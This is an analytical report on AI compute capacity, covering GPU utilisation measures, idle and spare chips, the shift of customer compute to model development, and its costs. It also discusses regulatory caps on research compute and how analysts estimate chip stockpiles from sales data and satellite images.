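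Training runs stop when hardware fails, so engineers regularly save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. After a failure, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. The effective training time ratio (ETTR) is the share of time in which a job makes lasting progress. *LayerCheck* (2026) defines it as training time divided by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) also includes time spent waiting in a queue in the total. The invented run lost 16.8 of its 168 hours, so its ETTR is 151.2 ÷ 168, or 90 per cent. The dashboard shows a higher figure because it counts chips as active while they repeat lost work.

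For a running job, the formula for MFU is:

MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip)

A token is a word or part of a word. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the FLOP per token in detail, but a common rule of thumb is six FLOP for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The invented run's model has 70 billion parameters, so each token takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. While the run is making progress, its 940 chips together process 886,000 tokens a second. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the MFU is 40 per cent.

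| Measure | Invented cluster | Result | Implication for spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 940 ÷ 1,000 chips | 94% | 60 chips are free |
| Activity reading | 160 ÷ 168 hours | 95% | Very little, since any program counts as activity |
| ETTR | 151.2 ÷ 168 hours | 90% | Fewer failures would yield more work, but no chip is free |
| MFU | 3.72 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 9.31 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 40% | Better software would yield more work, but no chip is free |

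Multiplying occupancy, ETTR and MFU gives 0.34, so the cluster uses about a third of its theoretical arithmetic capacity productively. Of the missing 66 percentage points, unassigned chips account for 6, interruptions for 9 and slow running for 51. Two thirds of the cluster's capacity is therefore wasted in a sense, but only about 60 of its 1,000 chips are free, not 660.

### Low MFU without free chips

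A running job loses most of its potential arithmetic because its chips spend time waiting for data. A chip can multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them, and in a large run it must also exchange results with thousands of other chips at every step. The operator usually can't give a waiting chip a second job, because the first job fills the chip's memory and will use the chip again within a fraction of a second.

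*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models of different sizes, all trained on the same four H100s. MFU was 12.4 per cent for the smallest, about 51 per cent for two mid-sized models and 41.8 per cent for the largest. All four chips had work throughout, but the smallest model's MFU was low because it required too little arithmetic between fixed delays.

Newer training methods also lower MFU. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, so the developer spends much of the compute on generating attempts. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run that used about 80 per cent of its resources for this kind of inference. Generating text from a large model leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, because memory speed limits how fast the model can generate.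 Reflection recovered some of that capacity for its finished model by adding a small model that guesses the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. This made generation 1.9 to 3 times as fast on the same chips.

An MFU figure also depends on the peak rate in its denominator. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so an analyst using the 8-bit peak would report the hypothetical run at 20 per cent. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100 per cent. Two companies' MFU figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same peak.

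Better software can still increase the work a developer gets done as much as a large delivery of chips would. If the hypothetical developer raised its MFU from 40 to 50 per cent, its 350,000 H100e of development compute would do as much work as 437,500 H100e at the old rate. But this gain makes a poor reserve, because engineers may need months to find it and a developer that has found it has every reason to use it immediately.

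### What the published figures measure

The lowest well-known figure for average GPU utilisation is 5 per cent, from Cast AI's *kubernetes optimization report*. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across groups of machines. According to *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026), the sample was about 23,000 clusters, all on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and it took its measurements before the organisations in its sample had switched that software on. These organisations probably had more waste than most, since they went on to use such a product.

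Rates vary widely even within this group. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* describes one organisation that reached 49 per cent on its H200s and 30 per cent on its H100s. Many business GPUs sit idle between occasional requests from an application, whereas an AI developer has a queue of experiments to run. If the 5 per cent average held for OpenAI, about 1.6 million of the 1.7 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025 would have been idle, which is not believable for a company that was renting more compute as fast as it could.

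Research clusters at large AI companies offer a closer comparison. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilisation, apparently the share of GPUs assigned to jobs, of 83 and 85 per cent at two Meta clusters with 16,000 and 8,000 A100s. Meta considered both clusters fully loaded, and any downtime created long queues. So most of the remaining 15 to 17 per cent was unavailable, because of failures, jobs displaced by more urgent ones, and leftover groups of chips too small for the next job. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, found median activity of 97 and 99 per cent, with most readings close to either zero or 100.

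xAI's figure is harder to interpret. In 2026 its new president, Michael Nicolls, called the training performance of its compute "embarrassingly low" in a memo quoted in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. He expected a significant improvement within two months. The Information then reported, citing a person who had seen the data in a memo, that xAI's MFU had recently been about 11 per cent across around 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that most competitors struggled to exceed 40 per cent.

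Later coverage mistook this MFU figure for the share of chips in use. In *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, Mujtaba equates 11 per cent with about 60,000 working GPUs. The same article gives 43 per cent for Meta and 46 per cent for Google. *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, on the Polish site benchmark.pl, also relays The Information and gives a range of 40 to 46 per cent for such companies. Neither article specifies the training jobs or the peak rate behind these numbers, so the numbers support only a rough comparison.

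The published reports are compatible with xAI having had either few free chips or many. MFU normally describes a single running job, but The Information attributed the low rate partly to pauses between bursts of training. If the memo's 11 per cent is an average that includes those pauses, it reflects both slow jobs and idle chips. In that case, if 94 per cent of the 500,000 chips were in use on average, running jobs would have had an MFU of about 12 per cent, and 30,000 chips would have been free. If running jobs had instead reached 40 per cent, only 27.5 per cent of the chips would have been in use on average, leaving about 360,000 free.

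xAI's later leases fit a large surplus better. Tech Stackups' *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, a summary of an online discussion, puts them at 220,000 GPUs for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google. This is weak evidence, partly because xAI was also moving to newer chips at Colossus 2 and might have released the older ones anyway.

Rod Evans, a vice president at Nvidia, estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the electricity a data centre draws goes to AI processing, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. In his example of a one-gigawatt site, cooling and power conversion take 20 per cent, and badly configured racks, failures and restarts take another 10 per cent. Nvidia gave these figures while promoting data centre designs that would recover some of the loss.

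Every GPU on such a site may be in use, so none of this shows how many chips are free. But the loss matters to an owner with hardware in a warehouse, because any power that operators freed at the racks could run stored chips if the hall had room and cooling for them. Evans noted that operators design sites for peak load and could use some of the margin.

### Gaps between runs, and chips that only look busy

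Developers train in bursts because each large run depends on the results of earlier ones. When a run ends, researchers study the model and decide what to try next, and the chips sit idle unless other jobs are waiting. A halt for safety reasons leaves chips idle in the same way. Training is also interrupted for shorter periods. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that was split into 28 runs over ten days by repeated stops and restarts. Failures caused some of the stops, and engineers made others to change the code. Across all of ByteDance's language model training over three months, deliberate restarts made up 17 per cent of recorded incidents.

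Starting a large run also leaves chips idle, because all of them must be available together. Suppose a run needs 8,000 chips and earlier jobs release them evenly over 12 hours. The average chip then waits six hours, and the operator loses 48,000 chip-hours before training begins. Shanghai AI Laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for large training runs to shorten their waits, so small evaluation jobs queued longest. Those jobs also used GPUs poorly. One coding test spent about 30 per cent of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19 per cent checking the programs the model had written, so the GPU was generating answers for only about half the time.

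A well-run laboratory fills gaps in chip use with work it can interrupt. Meta's scheduler, for example, can interrupt a job after it has run for two hours. A developer with a long queue of small experiments may therefore have almost no idle chips. It can still interrupt those experiments for a more important run, but their chips already count as development compute, so doing so speeds up one project, delays others, and adds nothing to surge capacity.

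Some chips that appear busy are doing no useful work. According to benchmark.pl, again relaying The Information, some researchers artificially raise their GPUs' activity readings so that managers won't give the hardware to another team. If the rule is to flag machines below 5 per cent activity, a team can keep its reservation by running a trivial program every few minutes. Teams have the most reason to do this when chips are scarce, because a team that gives up its allocation may wait weeks to get it back.

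Most measurements of wasted GPU time, meaning time assigned to jobs but not used, come from outside the leading laboratories, and they vary widely. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs at an academic cluster every second for a month. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61 per cent of their assigned time. For 15 per cent they had a program loaded but did almost nothing, often while waiting for data, and for 24 per cent they had no program loaded. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 319 GPUs at a university, found that half of all jobs averaged under 5 per cent activity, but jobs that were idle from start to finish took only 2.8 per cent of reserved GPU time. That time is the easiest to reclaim, because an operator can cancel such a job without harming anyone's work.

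Large companies also have idle chips, and occupancy can look high while many of the occupied chips do no work. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined about 40 million job records from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In 53 per cent of them, the scheduler had placed the job on a machine with enough GPUs, but the job never became ready to run. That figure is a share of records rather than GPU time, and many of the jobs may have been small or brief. In simulations based on the records, such jobs held 44 per cent of the cluster's GPUs. A scheduler that gave priority to the jobs most likely to start cut this to 27 per cent.

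### Spare machines for large runs

Operators keep some chips idle on purpose, to take over when others fail. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs will have a failure within three hours at 91 per cent. Since one failure can stop every chip in a run, ByteDance keeps some tested machines on standby. Wan and colleagues report that their system, which includes these machines, achieved an effective training time ratio (the share of total time spent on productive training) of up to 97 per cent over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

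The number of spare machines an operator needs depends on how often machines fail and how long repairs take. When Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs, or some 2,000 machines, hardware failed every 2.78 hours on average, or 8.6 times a day. If each failure takes one machine out of service for a day, about nine are out at any moment, or 0.4 per cent of the cluster. If repairs take a week, about 60 are out, or 3 per cent. The operator needs a few more spares than these averages to cover days with more failures than usual. The latest hardware may need a larger margin, because one fault can take a whole group of connected machines out of a job.

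Reflection's experience suggests that a developer that gave up its reserve of spare GPUs would lose more compute than it gained. On a 22-day run with 6,144 GPUs, the company had a goodput (the productive share of the run, similar to ETTR) of 77 per cent, and 92.3 per cent after it fixed the causes of some stoppages. The improvement was equivalent to adding about 1,200 GPUs, whereas a 3 per cent reserve of spares would be only about 180. Reflection can also pause less important jobs and take their machines when a large run needs replacements. A developer that works this way can keep its spares busy between failures, but it can't count them as additional compute for a surge.

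### China's scattered data centres

In early 2025, China appeared to have a large stock of installed but idle chips. TrendForce's *China's AI Compute Dilemma* (2025), relaying a Forbes report, described many data centres full of advanced GPUs but without users, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed to be short of compute. Chinese companies and local governments had rushed to buy Nvidia chips because of American export controls, without planning much for how to use them. China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, often in places with few customers. Some owners had enough GPUs for one large centre but split them among several small ones.

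Demand also changed after construction started. Many Chinese companies were building their own general-purpose models in 2023, so investors built sites for training. By 2024 many of those companies had turned to applications, which mainly need inference. TrendForce expected inference to grow towards half of the AI server market, and that growth may since have filled some of the empty halls. The March 2025 reports are therefore poor evidence of how many chips are idle in China now.

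Even if all those chips were available, they would not be equivalent to one large training cluster. Suppose two sites each have a copy of the invented cluster and train the 70-billion-parameter model together. If each site processes 4 million tokens per step, it computes for about 4.5 seconds and then has to send the other site about 140 gigabytes of corrections to the model. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, this takes 112 seconds, so the chips would work about 4 per cent of the time. Inside a typical H100 cluster, where each machine can send 3,200 gigabits per second, the same transfer takes about a third of a second.

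Mixing chips of different speeds causes a similar loss. If 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 chips half as fast split each step equally, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the cluster performs no better than the 1,000 fast chips alone. Engineers can give the slow chips smaller shares, but they first have to make the same software run well on both types.

Developers can work around the slow link by having the two sites exchange corrections less often. If they did so only once every 500 steps, the transfer would take about 5 per cent of the time. Such methods may produce a somewhat worse model for the same compute, and each site still needs enough chips to hold a complete copy. Scattered sites are better suited to jobs that need little communication, such as evaluating models, generating training data or attempting tasks for reinforcement learning. They could contribute substantially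 this way, given how much of Reflection's reinforcement learning run was inference. But the sites have many owners, so they count towards a developer's surge capacity only if that developer has rented them.

### How much a developer could recover in a week

No leading AI developer publishes its occupancy, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from older, smaller or less specialised clusters. The table gives three cases as shares of installed chips. They are judgements loosely based on the 15 to 17 per cent of capacity that was unused at Meta, the 2.8 per cent of reserved time taken up by idle jobs on the university cluster, and the 0.4 to 3 per cent of machines that might be under repair.

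| Share of installed chips | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with no job | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Assigned chips that do nothing and that managers can reclaim | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Less spares, repairs and chips too scattered to use | −3% | −3% | −2% |
| Recoverable within a week | 1% | 6% | 15% |

For the invented developer, with 850,000 installed H100e, the three cases come to 8,500, 51,000 and 127,500 idle H100e. The middle case is close to the 50,000 in its fixed figures. With the 45,000 H100e it can divert from customers in the same week, its seven-day surge ratio would be 1.15 in the low case and 1.49 in the high case, compared with 1.27 in the original estimate. A developer with good scheduling software and a long queue of experiments is probably nearer the low case, while one that has just reorganised its engineering team or finished a major run could be nearer the high case,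 at least for a while.

A week is enough for small jobs but short for a new large run. Reflection tests every repaired or newly added machine for two to two and a half hours before using it, which is a minor delay. Problems that appear only at full scale cause longer delays. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes training a model on 504 GPUs, reports a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. In the first week, most recovered chips would therefore go to experiments, evaluation and data generation.

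If 100,000 chips are idle on Monday because a run ended on Sunday, and the next run starts on Thursday, the developer has three days of spare compute, far short of the 90-day sustaining period. An estimate should average idle capacity over several months, including the gaps between runs, and exclude idle time that the developer could fill only with jobs short enough to finish before the next run begins.

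## Moving compute from customers to model development

Chips serving customers may be the largest reserve of compute a developer can use quickly, though counts of idle hardware exclude them because they are in use. They already have power, cooling and a running copy of the developer's model, and managers can reassign them by changing the requests they send. In the hypothetical developer's 90-day surge, chips that had been serving customers supply 225,000 of the 305,000 H100e.

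Some developers make small switches of this kind every day. Customers send fewer requests at night, which frees some of the capacity needed at the busiest hour. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it moved machines from serving to research and training each night. It used 278 machines for serving at the peak and about 227 on average, which left 18 per cent of its peak serving capacity for other work. In a surge, developers would also switch chips to model development at hours when customers want to use them.

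### How leading developers divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The $500 million also excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud bill for the year at about $6.8 billion, which leaves roughly a quarter for serving users.

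The best recent figures on how compute is split between customers and model development come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the split for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI has a separate estimate for all of 2025, based on press reports.

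| Developer and period | Serving customers | Development and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% paying, 5% free | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% paying, 7% free | At least 66% |

These are shares of spending, which match shares of chips only if chips cost the same for both kinds of work. Even so, the change at Anthropic is large. Its revenue rose fourteenfold between the two half-years, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from 44 to 27 per cent.

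That leaves Anthropic with less compute to divert. If it had moved half its customer compute, including that used for free users, to development in the first half of 2026, its development compute would have risen by about 25 per cent. The same move would have raised development compute by about 50 per cent at OpenAI in 2025, and would raise it by 64 per cent at the invented developer. Diverting customer compute can therefore add only modestly to development compute, even when sales are booming.

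Most of the extra compute would probably go to experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute at OpenAI, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments the leaders have already run, but Z.ai's share does not. All three estimates have wide margins of error.

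### Which jobs suit serving chips

Training and inference use much the same arithmetic, so most AI chips can do both, but training needs far more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold the parameter, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters this way therefore takes 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, before the model processes any text. Serving the same model with 8-bit numbers takes 70 gigabytes for the parameters and some space for customers' conversations, which two H100s can provide.

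Some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, suit inference much better than training. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and gave it about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Since memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text, an H20 can serve customers about as well as an H100 but would train a model several times more slowly. Because H100e measures arithmetic speed, it reflects the H20's value for training fairly well but badly understates its value for inference.

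Network links are a bigger obstacle for large pre-training runs, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Unlike the chips in such a run, copies of a model that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other, so the owner of a hall built only for serving can save money on the network between machines. The 70-billion-parameter model from the two-site example computes for about 4.5 seconds per step and then sends 140 gigabytes. If each machine sends 400 gigabits per second, an eighth of the speed in a typical H100 training cluster, the transfer takes 2.8 seconds and the chips work only 62 per cent of the time. The loss is far greater if the serving chips are also spread over several distant sites.

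Software adds further delay. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and engineers have to adapt and test training code for each type before a large run can use it. They have already done this for any type the company trains on, but the work could take weeks or months for a type it uses only for serving.

Chips that serve customers can also do the jobs that suit China's scattered data centres, such as evaluating models and generating training data, because those jobs are mostly inference. In reinforcement learning, a tightly linked cluster updates the model, but other chips can generate the attempts it learns from. Those chips periodically need an updated copy of the model. Sending a 70-gigabyte copy over a 10-gigabit link takes 56 seconds, or about 3 per cent of the time if the developer sends one every half hour. The attempts are text, so 10,000 of them at 20,000 tokens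 each take up only about 800 megabytes, which the same link can return in under a second.

Chips that serve customers are also well suited to running AI agents that write code or run experiments for the developer's researchers, because the hardware processes an agent's requests in the same way as a customer's. These agents could use a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models.

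Serving chips can help with pre-training indirectly by taking over other work from the training clusters. Suppose 60 per cent of the invented developer's development compute, or 210,000 H100e, generates attempts and data or runs agents. The developer could move that work to the 225,000 H100e it takes from customers, then use the 210,000 H100e this frees in its better-connected clusters for a larger pre-training run. The weak links between serving machines would therefore matter little, unless most of its development compute was already in pre-training.

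### The price of cutting off customers

Revenue per chip-hour gives a first estimate of what it would cost to move compute from customers to model development. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, or $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, each H100e-hour of serving would bring in about $13.

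The true revenue figure is probably lower. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its fleet did not shrink, its $8.95 billion compute bill comes to at most $1.72 per H100e-hour, which reduces the revenue to about $12.

OpenAI earned much less per chip in 2025, when it served a very large number of free users. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relays press reports of the audited accounts, gives its revenue as $13.07 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's fleet at 384,000 H100e at the start of that year and 1.74 million at the end. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate and half of it served users, OpenAI earned about $3.30 per H100e-hour spent serving them.

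The hypothetical developer moves 225,000 H100e from customers to model development for 90 days, a total of 486 million chip-hours. If free users account for about 21 per cent of its customer compute, as they do at Anthropic, it can take 95,000 H100e from them first and the remaining 130,000 from paying customers.

| Invented developer, half its customer compute for 90 days | H100e that were earning revenue | Revenue per H100e-hour | Revenue lost |
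|---|---|---|---|
| Only paying customers lose service | 225,000 | $12 | $5.8 billion |
| Free users lose service first | 130,000 | $12 | $3.4 billion |
| OpenAI's average for 2025, all users | 225,000 | $3.30 | $1.6 billion |

The developer would save little to offset this, because it pays for the chips either way. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, for example, require minimum payments regardless of use.

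Renting the same number of chips for 90 days would cost about $950 million at Epoch AI's 2024 price, so even at double that price, renting would usually be cheaper than turning away paying customers. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion, about half its compute bill for the quarter, on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. This spending contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. A commercial developer would therefore divert customers' chips on a large scale only if it could not rent enough elsewhere, or if it thought a lead in development was worth several billion dollars.

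A rich developer could afford the switch for a while. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, more than twenty times the largest loss in the table. But it also owed $69.8 billion over the following year under compute and other contracts, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A long surge would therefore cut the revenue that pays for the chips.

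Customers may also leave for good. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to years of compute while its customers can leave at any time. If the invented developer lost $5.8 billion during the surge and a fifth of that business never returned, it would lose about another $4.7 billion over the following year. It could limit the damage by slowing responses, tightening usage limits or moving customers to a smaller model. Each would free some chips without shutting anyone out, though customers who depend on the service for their own products would soon notice.

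Developers cannot reassign some of the compute that serves their customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran its models for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers of all kinds used about 40 per cent, so Anthropic may have been unable to move roughly a quarter of its customer compute to research. If the same were true of the invented developer, it would control only 337,500 H100e of its customer compute and would have to take two thirds of that to reach 225,000. OpenAI's claim on the chips that run its models at Microsoft has also weakened, because it stopped receiving a share of that revenue in April 2026.

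Owners can also take back chips they have rented out. Anthropic's lease of the Colossus clusters allowed either side to end it on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that neither side can now do so until initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceXAI could give notice and have the chips back just in time for a surge that must start within 90 days. Anthropic could not safely count the chips in its own 90-day figure, because it might lose them before the sustaining period ended.

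### Gan's model of the three uses

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a developer should take compute from customers or from capability research if a regulator wants more of it for safety research. Its model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. The developer starts with the division described earlier, in which customers get 45 per cent of compute.

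Capability advances faster with more research compute, but with diminishing returns. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator chooses the division of compute that minimises this risk while keeping customers' losses within a fixed budget and delaying no stage of capability by more than 12 months. Gan takes the scenario's 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate.

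The value of the service to customers also has diminishing returns, because it grows with the square root of their compute. Halving customer compute therefore removes 1 − √0.5, or 29 per cent, of the value. Gan's measure of value is not revenue, but if revenue followed the same curve, the invented developer would lose about $3.4 billion by halving paying customers' compute, instead of $5.8 billion.

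Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on whether research chips can serve customers once the takeoff period ends. Taking compute from capability research delays that date. If customers can then use all the chips that research no longer needs, their share of compute rises to 95 per cent, so they lose a lot by waiting and the safety compute should come from them now. If they can't use those chips, their share stays at 45 per cent, so they lose little by waiting and taking the compute from capability research hurts them less. The better source changes at a customer share of 63.5 per cent. With a budget of 11.5 per cent of customers' services, taking safety compute from customers and using more of it early cuts the scenario's risk from 75 to 51 per cent.

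A surge also depends on whether chips can be converted, in this case from serving customers to developing models. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. Anthropic's accounts also show at least 73 per cent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, which differs from the model's starting split. Gan finds that when research's share is above 64 per cent, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute even if all its chips can serve customers.

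Gan's model can't be used to measure idle capacity. Its three shares always total 100 per cent, so every chip has a use, and the regulator can observe each use and enforce the division. The model includes a limit on how much compute customers can absorb, but the regulator knows that limit too. A real developer could assign more chips to customers than they need and keep the surplus as a reserve.

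### Could a regulator cap research compute?

No American agreement currently sets such a cap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by six leading AI and chip companies in September 2026, provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its research share.

Suppose a rule froze the hypothetical developer's development compute at 350,000 H100e, and the developer secretly wanted to use another 225,000 that it had declared as serving customers. A large pre-training run would be hard to hide from an inspector with access to the site, because thousands of machines would exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks. Generating training data would be much easier to hide, because the chips would run the same model with the same software as before, and only who used the model and where its answers went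 would change.

An auditor could instead compare the developer's chips with its income. At $12 per chip-hour, moving 225,000 H100e away from paying customers would reduce revenue by $5.8 billion over 90 days. But the developer could hide the gap with an unreported gain in efficiency. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a mix of lower prices and better efficiency. If the hypothetical developer served the same customers with 40 per cent fewer chips and didn't report it, it would have 180,000 H100e to spare without losing revenue. It could also have an affiliate pose as a customer, pay for the service and pass the answers to the training team.

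Even partial evasion of a cap on capability research could undo much of its effect. In Gan's model, cutting this research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute extends the takeoff period from 18 to 22.1 months. If the developer secretly used another 10 per cent of its compute for research, on chips it had declared as serving customers, the same equation gives 20.1 months, eliminating about half of the delay.

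A cap on the size of individual pre-training runs is easier to enforce than a cap on all research compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of compute for customers. This would help auditors because real customers can confirm what service they received. But customers can't confirm how many chips it took to provide that service, so the regulator would have to raise the required amount of service whenever the models needed less compute to run.

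## Estimating a developer's reserve from outside

An outsider can estimate a developer's stockpile by subtracting the estimated number of chips its sites can power from the estimated number it has received. Both estimates are uncertain, usually by 15 per cent or more, and the stockpile is small compared with either. Public evidence can therefore put an upper limit on a stockpile, but it can rarely show that one exists.

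### Counting chips from sales

Chipmakers don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts estimate sales from financial data. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's sales database, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue among chip models using executives' comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and what each chip cost to make. For Amazon's and Huawei's chips, it relies on company statements and outside analysts.

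The error in an outside estimate depends on how much the seller discloses. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 per cent interval from 15 per cent below that figure to 17 per cent above it. Its estimate for Google's TPU v5e is 301,000, with an interval from 39 per cent below to 47 per cent above.

Price assumptions are a weak point in these estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a coding error that overstated the prices of Nvidia's chips in its model and therefore understated their number. Correcting the error pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above the figure Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its original level. Most other chips have no figure as good as Nvidia's to check an estimate against.

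### Assigning chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners uses financial analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft's share at about 21 per cent. Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 per cent, because at 11 per cent Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. It also adds 3 to 6 per cent to the big buyers' chip counts, since they pay less per chip.

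Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to an owning company. (The paper uses the word "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents.) Of the remainder, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI traced the chips by estimating each company's share of sales, not by following individual chips to their destination.

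The resulting totals for single companies are about as uncertain as the sales figures. At the end of 2025, Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e (range 4.25 to 5.85 million) and Meta 2.31 million (range 1.87 to 2.84 million).

### Finding the sites that have power

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need cooling equipment outdoors, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains how to get from such pictures to a number of chips. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each one, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so this gives the power available for computing:

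IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit was equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

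Few estimates are that close. When Epoch AI checked its model against other figures, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of those figures. Epoch AI had partly tuned the model to those cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

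Coverage in Epoch AI's database has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier edition, in which Epoch AI had located about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 per cent of working capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The database lists 96 sites, with a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative.

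Sites under about 100 megawatts make up much of what is missing. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess from outside, because they have no obvious external fans yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

### The subtraction

With both totals in hand, the estimate is simple:

stored chips = chips delivered − (site power for computing ÷ power per chip)

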